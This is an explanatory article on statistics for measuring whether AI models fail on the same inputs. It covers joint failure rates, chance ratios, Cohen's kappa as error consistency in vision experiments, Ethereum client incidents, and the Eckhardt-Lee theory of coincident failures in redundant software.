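# Measuring whether AI models fail independently

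## What it means for two AI models to fail independently

Two AI models fail independently when knowing that one got an input wrong doesn't help predict whether the other did too. This matters when someone uses one model as a backup for another, either to check its answers or to vote alongside it. The idea comes from hardware, where engineers run duplicate components so that one can keep working when the other breaks.

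Suppose two models each fail on 1% of inputs, and one serves as a backup for the other. If they fail independently, both fail on 1% of that 1%, or one input in ten thousand. If they fail on exactly the same inputs, both fail on 1%, and the backup prevents no failures. Each model's own score is the same in both cases, so the scores can't be used to tell the cases apart. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) write in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* that programs voting on a common output must fail independently, or at least differ enough that they rarely fail together. The 48 AI-written programs they tested did not fail independently. Two or more failed together on 429 test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

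### Counting joint failures

Any measurement starts from a list of items. An item is one test input on which both models run, such as an image, an exam question or a unit test for a piece of generated code. A model fails on an item when its output is wrong. (A server that is down causes trouble of another kind, which does not count as failure in this sense.) The failure rate of model A, written p_A, is the share of items on which A fails, and the joint failure rate p_AB is the share on which A and B both fail. The two models are independent on those items when

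p_AB = p_A × p_B

Suppose models A and B each fail 100 items on a 1,000-item test, including 60 that both fail. A two-by-two table fully describes how their right and wrong answers overlap. The numbers in brackets are the counts we would expect if the models failed independently.

| | B right | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 860 (810) | 40 (90) | 900 |
| **A fails** | 40 (90) | 60 (10) | 100 |
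| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, start from the same table for pairs of classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. They compare ten statistics that measure how much the classifiers in a team differ, and note that this diversity has no generally accepted definition. One of the ten, the double-fault measure, is the joint failure rate, here 0.06. They call a right-or-wrong record an "oracle" output because it requires knowing the correct label of every item.

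The table doesn't record what the wrong answers were. An item on which both models fail goes into the same cell whether their wrong answers were the same or different. This can matter a good deal for a backup. If every item has one right answer, comparing A's and B's outputs will always show a difference on the 80 items where exactly one of them fails. On the 60 where both fail, it will show a difference only if their wrong answers differ.

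The 10 in the lower right cell is the number of shared failures expected if B's failures are unrelated to A's. B fails on one item in ten overall, so it would be expected to fail on one tenth of the 100 items that A got wrong. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, write this for two programs as F_i × F_j / T, the product of the two failure counts divided by the number of tests. The actual count will vary by chance. Their method models this variation by keeping both failure counts fixed and distributing the failures at random over the tests. The resulting hypergeometric distribution has a standard deviation of about 2.8 in this example, so a count of 15 would be unremarkable. A count of 60 is more than 17 standard deviations above the expected 10, so chance is not a serious explanation for it.

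Random dealing assumes that a model is equally likely to fail on every item, which is rarely true of a real test. Some questions are hard for nearly everyone, and these alone can push joint failures above the chance level even if the two models have no training data or design in common. Nogueira and colleagues respond by analysing ordinary tests separately from edge cases (inputs at the limits of what a problem allows), which reduces this effect without removing it. An excess of joint failures over chance therefore shows that the models' failures coincide, but does not explain why.

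### Conditional failure probability and its ratio to chance

Someone who relies on B to catch A's mistakes cares mostly about one row of the table, the one where A fails. The conditional failure probability, P(B fails | A fails), is the share of A's failures on which B fails as well:

P(B fails | A fails) = p_AB / p_A

In the example, B also fails on 60 of A's 100 failures, a rate of 0.6. B gets the other 40 right, so as a backup it could correct at most 40% of A's failures, and a system reaches that limit only if it can tell which answer to trust when the two differ. Error consistency, the measure common in image-recognition experiments, uses the whole table, including the items that both models get right.

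A conditional probability of 0.6 sounds like strong dependence, but taken alone it shows nothing of the kind. If B failed on 60% of all items, and did so quite independently of A, it would also fail on 60% of A's failures. What is missing is a comparison with B's ordinary failure rate:

P(B fails | A fails) / p_B = p_AB / (p_A × p_B)

The right-hand side is the observed joint failure rate divided by the rate that independence predicts. In the example it equals 0.6/0.1, or 6. If B instead failed on 60% of items independently of A, it would equal 1. Values below 1 mean that the models fail together less often than independence predicts.

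*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) introduced this ratio, for any number of models, to study people who get a bad outcome from every automated decision, such as a job applicant whom every employer's screening software rejects. The paper divides by the chance level because the joint failure rate alone is hard to compare between systems, since less accurate models fail together more often merely because they fail more often. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted a measure that would still detect repeated failures on the same person when the models are highly accurate.

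The ratio and the conditional probability also diverge when models are accurate. Suppose A and B each fail on only 10 of the 1,000 items and share 5 failures. If they failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would be 10 × 10 / 1,000, or 0.1. The conditional failure probability is 0.5, a little lower than before, but the ratio rises from 6 to 50.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The conditional probability is how often B fails when A has failed, which matters to an operator once A has gone wrong, and it is slightly better for the second pair. The ratio measures how badly an engineer would have misjudged the pair by multiplying its failure rates. For the first pair, she would have expected 10 joint failures in a thousand items and seen 60. For the second, she would have expected 1 in ten thousand and seen 50. For a user who simply wants few joint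 failures, the relevant number is the joint failure rate itself, which is 6% for the first pair and 0.5% for the second.

The ratio also varies widely when counts are small. With a chance level of 0.1 shared failures, a single item that both models fail gives a ratio of 10, and fully independent models would produce at least one such item in about one test in ten. Five shared failures are far more than chance would explain, but a ratio of 10 or 20 from a test with so few failures is not convincing until the experimenter has run more items.

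The conditional probability also depends on which model's failure is the condition. If A fails on 100 items and B fails on 60, all among those 100, then P(B fails | A fails) is still 0.6, but P(A fails | B fails) is 1. A is therefore useless as a backup for B, while B is of some use as a backup for A because it succeeds on 40 of the items A fails. The ratio doesn't depend on the order of the models, and in this example it is 10.

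The ratio cannot exceed 10 for that pair. Two models cannot fail together more often than the more reliable one fails at all, so p_AB is at most the smaller of p_A and p_B, and the ratio is at most 1 divided by the larger. (This limit on p_AB is the upper Fréchet–Hoeffding bound.) For models that fail often, the ceiling is low enough to make the ratio misleading. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of agents, language models set to carry out tasks, in which one agent hands its work to the other. When both agents used the same model, the first failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. The conditional failure probability is about 0.92, which is close to total overlap. The ratio is only about 2.5, which is nearly the highest value those failure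 rates permit, but it makes the pair look fairly independent compared with the running example, where the ratio is 6. The paper reports the same weakness in other common statistics of dependence, as well as cases where a difference in failure rates reversed the apparent order of two conditions.

Some of that overlap may have arisen because the second agent worked on the first agent's output and could have inherited its mistakes. Inheritance is unlikely to explain all of it, because the association between the failures fell significantly when Bhardwaj and colleagues used a different model for the second agent.

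Dependence between failures can help or hurt, depending on how the steps are combined. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) works through a case of two steps in an agent's run that each fail about 5% of the time. If the steps were independent, both would fail on 0.25% of runs, but the measured figure was 1.67%. When both steps must succeed for the run to succeed, this overlap helps, because more of the failures fall on the same runs and fewer runs fail in total (8.33% instead of 9.75%). When the steps are backups for each other, the run fails only if both do, and the same overlap makes that 6.7 times as frequent as it would be under independence. The rest of the discussion of the value of independence concerns the backup arrangement.

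| Pair | Failure rates | Joint failure by chance | Joint failure observed | P(B fails given A fails) | Ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 10%, 10% | 1% | 6% | 0.60 | 6 | 10 |
| Rare failures | 1%, 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.50 | 50 | 100 |
| Same-model agents of Bhardwaj and colleagues | 39.4%, 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 0.92 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Two steps of a security agent | 5%, 5% | 0.25% | 1.67% | 0.33 | 6.7 | 20 |

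### The contrast with programs written to one protocol

The same problem is simpler in conventional software. Ethereum, a blockchain network, deliberately has no single official program. Its operators choose among several clients, programs that separate teams wrote in different languages to one specification, so that a bug in one client need not stop the network. A consensus client computes the network's next state from its current state and a new block. For a given state and block, it either fails every time or never fails. The specification is an executable reference program, which determines which result is correct.

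Under these conditions, comparing outputs is a powerful test, since any difference between two clients proves that at least one of them is wrong. In *SpecTrum*, Jeong, Dan and colleagues (2026) generated 21,444 inputs, ran them through five Ethereum consensus clients and the reference program, and found 27 distinct divergences. One client, Lodestar, stored 64-bit integers as JavaScript numbers, which cannot represent all of them, and read the largest one back as zero. Another, Nimbus, crashed on a state with an empty list of validators (the participants who propose and attest to blocks), while the others rejected that state. The inputs were deliberately extreme, and only 4 of the 27 divergences remained when the clients ran their full set of checks. Still, each of the 27 came with a reproducible input and a reference result for comparison.

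Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not detect an error that the reference program shares with some of the clients. It would instead attribute the fault to the correct clients, because they differ from the reference program.

Two incidents on Ethereum's test networks in early 2025 illustrate this. Both involved execution clients, the programs that process transactions. Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* reports that three clients on the Holesky network, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the same wrong address in their settings and accepted an invalid block. Most of the network ran one of the three, so a large majority endorsed the wrong result. Two other clients, Erigon and Reth, operated correctly, according to Blockworks' *Holesky hiccup tests Ethereum’s resilience*. This made the discrepancy visible, even though a majority vote would have chosen the wrong result.

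Nine days later, clients on the Sepolia network failed without disagreeing with one another. The specification required them to raise an error if a certain contract emitted a record of an unexpected form. Sepolia's version of the contract emitted such records, and *Sepolia Pectra fork incident recap* (van der Wijden, 2025) reports that all clients followed the rule, so nodes began to produce empty blocks. The fault was in the rule itself. The damage stayed small because the problem arose from Sepolia's own configuration and could not have occurred on the main network, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *sepolia pectra incident* (2025). *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail* (2024) describes a more serious case, a design flaw in DNSSEC, the security extension of the internet's address system. The flaw left virtually all implementations open to attack, and a single malicious packet could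 stall the most popular one for as long as 16 hours.

Writing programs separately, then, does not guarantee that they fail independently, even if they are deterministic, but a deterministic program at least fails on the same inputs every time. Language models commonly choose their output partly at random, so a model can fail on an item in one run and get it right in the next. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses five separate runs of each model on every item. Rewording a prompt can also shift failures from some items to others, so a measured overlap depends partly on the prompt. Benchmarks, the collections of items on which researchers compare models, contain errors and change between versions, and a mistake in the answer key can make two models appear to fail on an item that both got right. Some tasks have no agreed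 right answer. For this reason, Nogueira and colleagues excluded six programming problems with several valid outputs, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest counting rejections instead of errors in hiring.

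## Error consistency in image-recognition experiments

Error consistency reduces the table of right and wrong answers to a single number. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced it in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) to test whether image-recognition networks make the same mistakes as people. Its formula is Cohen's kappa (κ), which dates from 1960 and which researchers in psychology and medicine use to measure how well two raters agree. Geirhos and colleagues applied it to whether each answer was right, rather than to the answer itself.

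### From right-or-wrong records to κ

For this purpose, two models agree on an item when both get it right or both fail. In the running example, each model fails on 100 of 1,000 items and 60 of those failures coincide, so both are right on 860 items. The observed agreement is

p_obs = (860 + 60) / 1,000 = 0.92

That looks high, but accurate models agree on most items simply because both are usually right. If these two failed independently, both would be right on 81% of items (0.9 × 0.9) and both would fail on 1% (0.1 × 0.1). The agreement expected by chance is therefore

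p_exp = (1 − p_A) × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B = 0.82

The observed agreement exceeds chance by 0.10, while perfect agreement would exceed it by 0.18. Dividing one by the other gives

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp) = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 0.56

Models that fail independently have a κ of about 0, and models with identical records have a κ of 1. A negative κ means the models agree less often than expected by chance.

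κ looks different from the measures based on joint failures, but it contains the same information. Written out in failure rates, p_obs equals 1 − p_A − p_B + 2p_AB, and p_exp equals 1 − p_A − p_B + 2(p_A × p_B). Most of this cancels in the subtraction:

p_obs − p_exp = 2 × (p_AB − p_A × p_B)

The bracket is the joint failure rate minus its chance level, 0.06 − 0.01 in the example. It is also the covariance of the two failure records, with failures coded as 1 and right answers as 0. The factor of 2 appears because, at fixed failure rates, each additional shared failure means one more item that both models get right. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) derive the same identity, κ = 2 × covariance / (1 − p_exp), and interpret κ as a measure of whether two observers find the same items difficult.

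The ordinary correlation coefficient divides the same covariance by the product of the two records' standard deviations. When both models fail equally often, this divisor equals the one used for κ, so κ equals the correlation (0.05/0.09, or 0.56, in the example). When the failure rates differ, κ is closer to zero than the correlation. Geirhos and colleagues did not report correlations because, they said, statisticians consider them unsuitable for measuring agreement.

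For two models with the same failure rate p, κ also translates directly into the conditional failure probability:

P(B fails | A fails) = p + κ × (1 − p)

So κ measures how far B's failure rate rises towards 100% when A fails. In the example, B normally fails on 10% of items, and a κ of 0.56 means it fails on 60% of the items A fails on, which is 56% of the way from 10% to 100%. If the two models' failure rates differ but you know both, you can still calculate the joint failure rate from a published κ, because p_AB = p_A × p_B + κ × (1 − p_exp) / 2.

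κ does better than the ratio to chance on models that fail often. For the same-model agents of Bhardwaj and colleagues, whose ratio was only 2.5 although their failures overlapped almost totally, κ is 0.92.

### What accuracy does to κ

If both models get every item right, p_exp is 1 and κ is undefined because the formula divides by zero. If exactly one model is perfect, κ is 0 whatever the other's accuracy, because there are no joint failures and none are expected under independence. κ therefore can't distinguish a backup that never fails from one that fails at unrelated times, a distinction an operator would want to make.

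Unequal accuracy causes a more common problem. Suppose model A is right on 95% of items and model B on 70%, and B fails on every item that A fails. Out of 1,000 items, A fails on 50, B on 300 and both on 50. The models agree on 750 items (700 right and 50 wrong), so p_obs is 0.75. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30, or 0.68. This gives

κ = (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.22

B fails every item that A fails, so P(B fails | A fails) is 1 and B could not correct any of A's mistakes. κ is only 0.22, usually read as weak agreement, because B also fails 250 items that A gets right. Those items are five sixths of B's failures, so A is a useful backup for B. κ is symmetric, so it is 0.22 whichever model serves as the backup.

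No other pattern of failures would have produced a higher κ at these accuracies. Two models can agree on at most 1 − |p_A − p_B| of the items, as Geirhos and colleagues show, and they reach that limit when the better model's failures all lie among the weaker model's. If A is the better model, the highest possible κ is

κ_max = 2 × p_A × (1 − p_B) / (1 − p_exp)

κ also has a lower limit, which is close to zero for accurate models. If two models each fail on 10% of items and never on the same one, their failures are perfectly complementary, yet their κ is −0.11, only slightly below the 0 expected from independent failures. κ can reach −1 only if each model is right on exactly half of the items and there is no item that both get right.

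| Pair | Failure rates | Joint failure | P(B fails given A fails) | κ | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 10%, 10% | 6% | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Rare failures, half of them shared | 1%, 1% | 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Never fail together | 10%, 10% | 0% | 0 | −0.11 | 1 |
| B shares all of A's failures | 5%, 30% | 5% | 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| A never fails | 0%, 30% | 0% | no value | 0 | 0 |
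| Same-model agents of Bhardwaj and colleagues | 39.4%, 37.2% | 36.3% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

### Networks and people on the same images

Geirhos and colleagues wanted to know whether networks and people recognise objects by similar means, which accuracy can't show. Systems that work alike should fail on the same inputs, so a κ near zero is evidence that they work differently. But similar mistakes don't prove a similar method, just as two sorting programs can work differently and still return the same list.

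Most of the human data came from an earlier experiment with ten people. Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The images included 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes and 1,280 "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The researchers added ordinary photographs, which two people had classified. People and networks both got about 96% of the photographs right, which left few failures to compare. This was one reason for using altered images.

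The models tested included 16 convolutional networks, which process an image through successive layers of learned filters. They ranged from AlexNet, from 2012, to much deeper networks such as ResNet-152. All 16 were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Another network, CORnet-S, has feedback loops modelled on the brain, and its developers had called it the best current model of the brain pathway that recognises objects.

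| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, the highest of any pair | 0.793 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |
| Two people, on average | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person, on average | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person, on average | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person, on average | 0.066 |

In all three experiments with altered images, the networks agreed with one another more than people did. Average κ was higher for networks from the same design family, but it was nearly as high for pairs from different families, and the highest value came from two networks of different families, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. Despite its feedback loops, CORnet-S failed on much the same images as the conventional ResNet-50.

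These figures are discouraging for anyone hoping to use one network as a backup for another. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 each failed on about 82% of the cue conflict images. At that failure rate, a κ of 0.711 implies that ResNet-50 was right on only about 5% of the images that CORnet-S got wrong, compared with 18% if the failures had been independent. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that ensembles, which combine the answers of several networks, may work less well than people would like for the same reason. The experiment can't show how much of the overlap in failures comes from shared training data and how much from similar design, because all 16 conventional networks had learned from ImageNet.

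Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not reliably make more human-like errors. Accuracy had no measurable relation to a network's κ with people on cue conflict images and line drawings. More accurate networks were more consistent with people on silhouettes but less consistent on ordinary photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude from the values near zero that people and networks very likely use different strategies. Part of that evidence is weaker than it looks, because the accuracies were so far apart that κ could not have been high. On the cue conflict images, where an answer counted as right if it named the shape, the ten people averaged about 78% and ResNet-50 scored 18%. At those accuracies κ cannot exceed roughly 0.12, so the observed 0.068 is more than half of the maximum. On line drawings, with people at 87% and ResNet-50 at 14%, the limit is about 0.05. The people were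 much closer to one another in accuracy, so the limit on κ between them was much higher, and they reached 0.331.

The difference between people who recognised most of the shapes and networks that recognised few is large, but it is mainly a difference in accuracy, and κ was supposed to measure something beyond accuracy.

The same difficulty affects a follow-up by Geirhos and colleagues, which compared four networks that relied on shape to different degrees. As the share of shape-based decisions rose from about 21% to 81%, κ with people rose from 0.066 to 0.195. Relying on shape may well make a network's errors more human-like, but it also makes the network right more often on these images, which by itself raises the limit on κ.

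### Copying and the uncertainty of κ

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, gave κ a more concrete meaning. They imagine one classifier copying the other's result on a randomly chosen share of the items and producing an independent result on the rest. If both classifiers have the same accuracy, κ equals the share copied.

We can check this on the running example. If B copies A's result on 55.6% of items, it copies 55.6 of A's 100 failures. On the other 44.4, it fails at its own rate of 10%, which adds 4.4 more and gives the 60 shared failures in the table. A set of questions that are hard for both models would produce the same table without any copying.

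When accuracies differ, κ is the copied share multiplied by a correction factor. For right-or-wrong records, with A as the model copied from, the factor is

f = 2 × p_A × (1 − p_A) / (1 − p_exp)

The factor f depends on which model is assumed to copy the other. In the earlier example, the two models had accuracies of 0.95 and 0.70 and a κ of 0.22. If the weaker model copies the better one, f is 0.30 and the copied share is 74%, with the weaker model failing on everything it doesn't copy. If the better model copies the weaker one, f is 1.31 and the copied share is 17%, with the better model getting everything else right. Both accounts produce exactly the same table, so we can't tell from the data whether a κ of 0.22 reflects a lot of copying or rather little.

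The factor is 1 whenever the model copied from is right on exactly half of the items. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend choosing images on which people are right about half the time, so that κ gives the copied share whatever the network's accuracy. Their practical advice is to aim for an accuracy of around 75% and no more than 90%. Psychologists usually aim for moderate difficulty anyway, to keep participants motivated.

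Klein and colleagues were also concerned that researchers had published κ values without indicating their uncertainty. They compute a confidence interval using the bootstrap, which draws a new set of N items at random from the original N, allowing repeats. Each item keeps both models' results together, which preserves the overlap between them. They compute κ for the new set, repeat the procedure many times, and use the range of the middle 95% of the values as the interval.

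For experiments that have not yet been run, Klein and colleagues simulate records with the copying model. At a true κ of 0.5, the 95% interval is still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, which is roughly the difference between people and networks in an influential benchmark from 2021. The intervals are even wider for very accurate or very inaccurate classifiers, and Klein and colleagues advise collecting at least 1,000 trials per classifier. Even then, the estimate remains imprecise. For the running example, which has 1,000 items, a standard large-sample approximation gives an interval from about 0.47 to 0.64.

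The bootstrap also gives values that are too low when failures are rare. A model that fails on two of 400 items will have no failures in about one resample in seven. In those resamples κ is 0, or undefined if the other model also has no failures, and the zeros lower the results.

Klein and colleagues also provide a significance test, which assumes that the two classifiers fail independently. Each simulation draws a plausible accuracy for each classifier, given its number of right and wrong answers, and then generates independent records at those accuracies. The p-value is the share of simulations in which κ is at least as far from zero as the measured value. A significant result shows that two classifiers are not independent, but not that one pair has a higher κ than another.

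With these tools, Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 benchmark model-vs-human, which compares 52 networks with people on 17 sets of altered images. Their results supported its main conclusion that people were more consistent with one another than any network was with people. The ranking of the networks was less secure, because every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. Across 10,000 resamples, the rank correlation with the published order (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.88, which means that about 94% of network pairs kept their order. (The paper gives 88%, but that is τ itself, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reversed order.) The broad order is therefore fairly stable, but a difference of one place, such as between tenth and eleventh, means little.

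Klein and colleagues found a similar result on Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain. A network trained with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions, came first for consistency with people, but any of the other networks in the top ten could have been second. This result is less certain than the one for model-vs-human because Brain-Score does not store the networks' individual answers, so the researchers had to simulate the answers and assume the accuracies.

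Requiring that intervals not overlap is also a strict standard for comparing two networks that saw the same images. Athreya and Malladi note that much of the uncertainty in such a comparison is common to both networks. For example, an unusually awkward set of images affects both κ values. Bootstrapping the difference between the κ values would give a narrower interval, and some of the differences that seemed to disappear in the reanalysis might reappear.

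### Whether newer vision models fail more like people

Since 2020, vision models have become much more accurate on distorted images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 of them in *LAION-C* on six artificial distortions, including pictures rebuilt from small tiles and pictures covered with stickers. They chose distortions unlikely to occur in training data from the web. They also collected 11,400 answers from 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best person, but κ between models and people still ranged from 0 to 0.4, much as it had for older models. Li and colleagues conclude that the models improved by means that people don't use.

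Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, suspected that averaging over many distortions was hiding differences. They sorted the conditions of the model-vs-human benchmark by how much each lowered people's accuracy and excluded the most severe, on which people could only guess. None of the 31 models they tested was as consistent with people in its errors as people were with one another. Convolutional networks came closer than vision transformers (a newer design that analyses an image as a set of patches) under mild distortions, but vision transformers came closer under strong ones. Under heavy blurring or noise, the convolutional networks had a κ near zero. Models trained on both images and text did comparatively well throughout.

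But sorting by human difficulty doesn't equalise the models' accuracies. A convolutional network that fails on nearly every heavily blurred image would have a κ near zero with a fairly accurate person, regardless of which few images it got right.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers who both failed on an image chose the same wrong category. The two kinds of agreement sometimes came apart. On low-contrast images, people and models tended to fail together but gave different wrong answers. κ counts such failures in the same way as identical mistakes. (CAPA, a relative of κ for language models, does take the choice of wrong answer into account.)

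Altering the test images can also change a model's κ, even when the model stays the same. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the images before showing them to a CLIP-type network. Its average κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, the highest value yet on model-vs-human. The previous record was 0.31, set by Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had turned into a classifier. Those researchers had suggested that learning to generate images made Imagen's mistakes more human-like. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen shrinks every image to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they shrank the images in the same way for the CLIP-type network, its κ rose to 0.35, although it is not an image generator.

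Their explanation is that people who see an image for only 200 milliseconds take in mostly coarse detail, so blurring gives the network roughly the same information. κ therefore depends on the whole system, including any resizing or filtering done before an image reaches the model.

Athreya and Malladi tested 45 recent commercial models on 80 silhouettes and compared their answers with those of ten people from the experiment behind the 2020 silhouette results. κ between pairs of people averaged 0.489 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the average person, but only four of those reached the human average for κ.

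| Model | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.719 | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.775 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.775 | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.762 | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.851 | 0.493 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.787 | 0.389 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.812 | 0.329 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.825 | 0.319 |

The accuracies here are close enough to the human figure that limits on κ explain little of the variation. The values also show no steady trend from one version to the next, since the two successors of Claude Opus 4.6 have much lower values at similar accuracy. Each value is quite uncertain because it is based on only 80 images. Some of the highest values among the 45 models will also be high by luck, so it is unclear whether any of the four fails more like people than the rest of the leading group does.

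*AppCon-Bench* (2026) reports a more regular pattern in how models judge the appearance of materials. Larger vision-language models, with 27 to 38 billion parameters, tended to agree with people more than smaller ones did. The paper also uses Cohen's kappa, but apparently calculates it from the answers themselves, so its values are not comparable with error consistency.

Someone choosing a backup needs to know how pairs of models compare, and these comparisons between models and people give some information about that. In Athreya and Malladi's data, the right-or-wrong record of Claude Opus 4.6 had a correlation of 0.81 with the share of people who got each image right. (This is higher than its κ of 0.589 partly because the human figures are averages over ten people, which vary less than a single right-or-wrong record.) If two models each had a correlation of 0.81 with people, their correlation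 with each other would have to be at least 0.31. If each had a correlation of 0.53, the figure for the image model SigLIP, their correlation with each other could be zero. Models that closely resemble people in their failures therefore can't be independent of one another, but models that don't may be independent or may fail together, as the networks of 2020 did.

### From test images to systems in use

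Researchers choose test images that people and models fail on fairly often, because estimates of κ are unstable when failures are rare. A system in use may fail on 1% of its inputs or fewer. In a test of 1,000 items, two models with a 1% failure rate would each fail about ten times. If they failed together on five items, κ would be 0.49, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. Harder images give a more stable estimate, but it applies to ordinary inputs only if the models' failures overlap to the same degree there, and the image experiments give no particular reason to think they do. Xu and colleagues found that even the order of the model families changed with the severity of the distortion.

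κ also depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of clear images and 50% of blurred ones, and fail independently within each group, so that κ is 0 for each group. In a mixed set of 500 clear and 500 blurred images, each model fails on 30%, so independence across the whole set would predict 90 joint failures. The expected number is 130, because both models' failures are concentrated among the blurred images, and κ for the mixed set is 0.19. The model-vs-human benchmark computes κ separately for each strength of distortion and averages the results, which is sensible for comparing strategies. But an operator whose cameras produce clear images by day and blurred ones at night has a mixed set, and would underestimate joint failures if she relied on the average.

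These experiments also simplify the task. The models choose from 16 categories, and each image has one accepted label. In the silhouette experiment, Athreya and Malladi excluded answers that their software couldn't interpret, on the reasonable ground that a refusal is not evidence about vision. GPT-5.4 Pro gave six such answers to the 80 images. But if the main model fails and the backup refuses to answer, the backup hasn't helped the operator. Counting refusals as failures could change κ considerably in a test this small.

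A conventional image classifier normally gives the same answer every time it processes an image, so one run is enough to record which images it gets right. Athreya and Malladi approximated this by running the commercial models once per image, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. This setting removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words. At the higher temperatures common in everyday use, a model's κ with any other model will vary from run to run.

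## Random sampling and the failure probability of each input

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks an unlikely token. Whether the model gets an input right or wrong in a single run therefore depends partly on chance.

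To separate the luck from the model, we replace "A fails on x" with a probability. The per-input failure probability θ_A(x) is the probability that model A fails on input x when someone runs it again and again. For a program that always gives the same output, θ is either 0 or 1. For a language model it can be anything in between. The failure rate is the average of θ over all inputs, which we write with E for "expected value":

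p_A = E[θ_A(x)]

Suppose models A and B both have a θ of 0.02 on 90% of inputs and 0.8 on the other 10%. Each model's failure rate is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 9.8%.

### Joint failure when each model runs once

If the models run separately on the same input, the probability that both fail on it is θ_A(x) × θ_B(x). Averaging this over inputs gives the joint failure rate:

p_AB = E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

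The second step is just the definition of covariance, rearranged. The covariance is positive if B tends to have a high θ on the inputs where A does. For two runs of a single model, both factors are the same and the covariance becomes a variance:

E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The variance of θ across inputs is never negative, so two runs of one model fail together at least as often as expected by chance. The two rates are equal only if θ is the same on every input.

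In the example, A and B have identical θ, so either formula applies. The easy inputs contribute 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.0004 and the hard ones 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064. The models fail together on 6.4% of inputs, compared with the 0.96% expected by chance.

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) explains the excess using the example of two emergency cooling pumps. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably stressful for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. The same reasoning applies to the two models. Once A has failed, the probability that the input is hard rises from 10% to 82%, and B's probability of failing rises from 9.8% to 66%.

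### From random programmers to random runs

Eckhardt and Lee developed this mathematics at NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), for systems such as flight control in which several programs vote on each output. They treated the programmer as randomly chosen and defined θ(x) as the share of all potential programmers whose program would fail on input x. With a language model, each run replaces a newly hired programmer, and the formulas stay the same.

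Eckhardt and Lee proved that programs chosen at random from this population fail independently only if θ is constant, apart from inputs that never occur. They thought a constant θ unlikely in most applications. They also warned against taking a low θ as a sign of independence, because the variance of θ measures the departure from independence. For example, a model that always fails on the same 1% of inputs is much better than one that fails with probability 0.3 on every input, but rerunning the first model never helps, while reruns of the second fail independently.

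To show how much the assumption of independence could matter, they invented a population of programs with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000. All the programs succeed on about 99% of inputs, and no input makes more than a tenth of them fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With the assumed variation in θ, getting below that rate takes seventeen programs.

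Voting can even increase failures on inputs where θ exceeds one half, because most voters are likely to be wrong on them, and adding voters makes this more likely. In the running example, suppose a system runs the model several times and fails whenever most of the runs do. With three runs it fails on 9.1% of inputs, compared with 9.8% for a single run. If the runs failed independently, the three-run rate would be 2.7%. With five runs the system fails on 9.4% of inputs, and with very many runs it fails on 10%, because it then gets every hard input wrong.

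### When two models can do better than chance

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs written by different methods, each with its own θ. This version applies to two language models, with θ_A and θ_B. The variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative, so joint failures can be rarer than under independence.

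This happens when the inputs that are hard for A are easier than average for B. Suppose each model again has a θ of 0.8 on a tenth of inputs and 0.02 on the rest, but the hard tenths don't overlap. The failure rates are still 9.8%, but the models now fail together on only 0.35% of inputs, about a third of the chance level.

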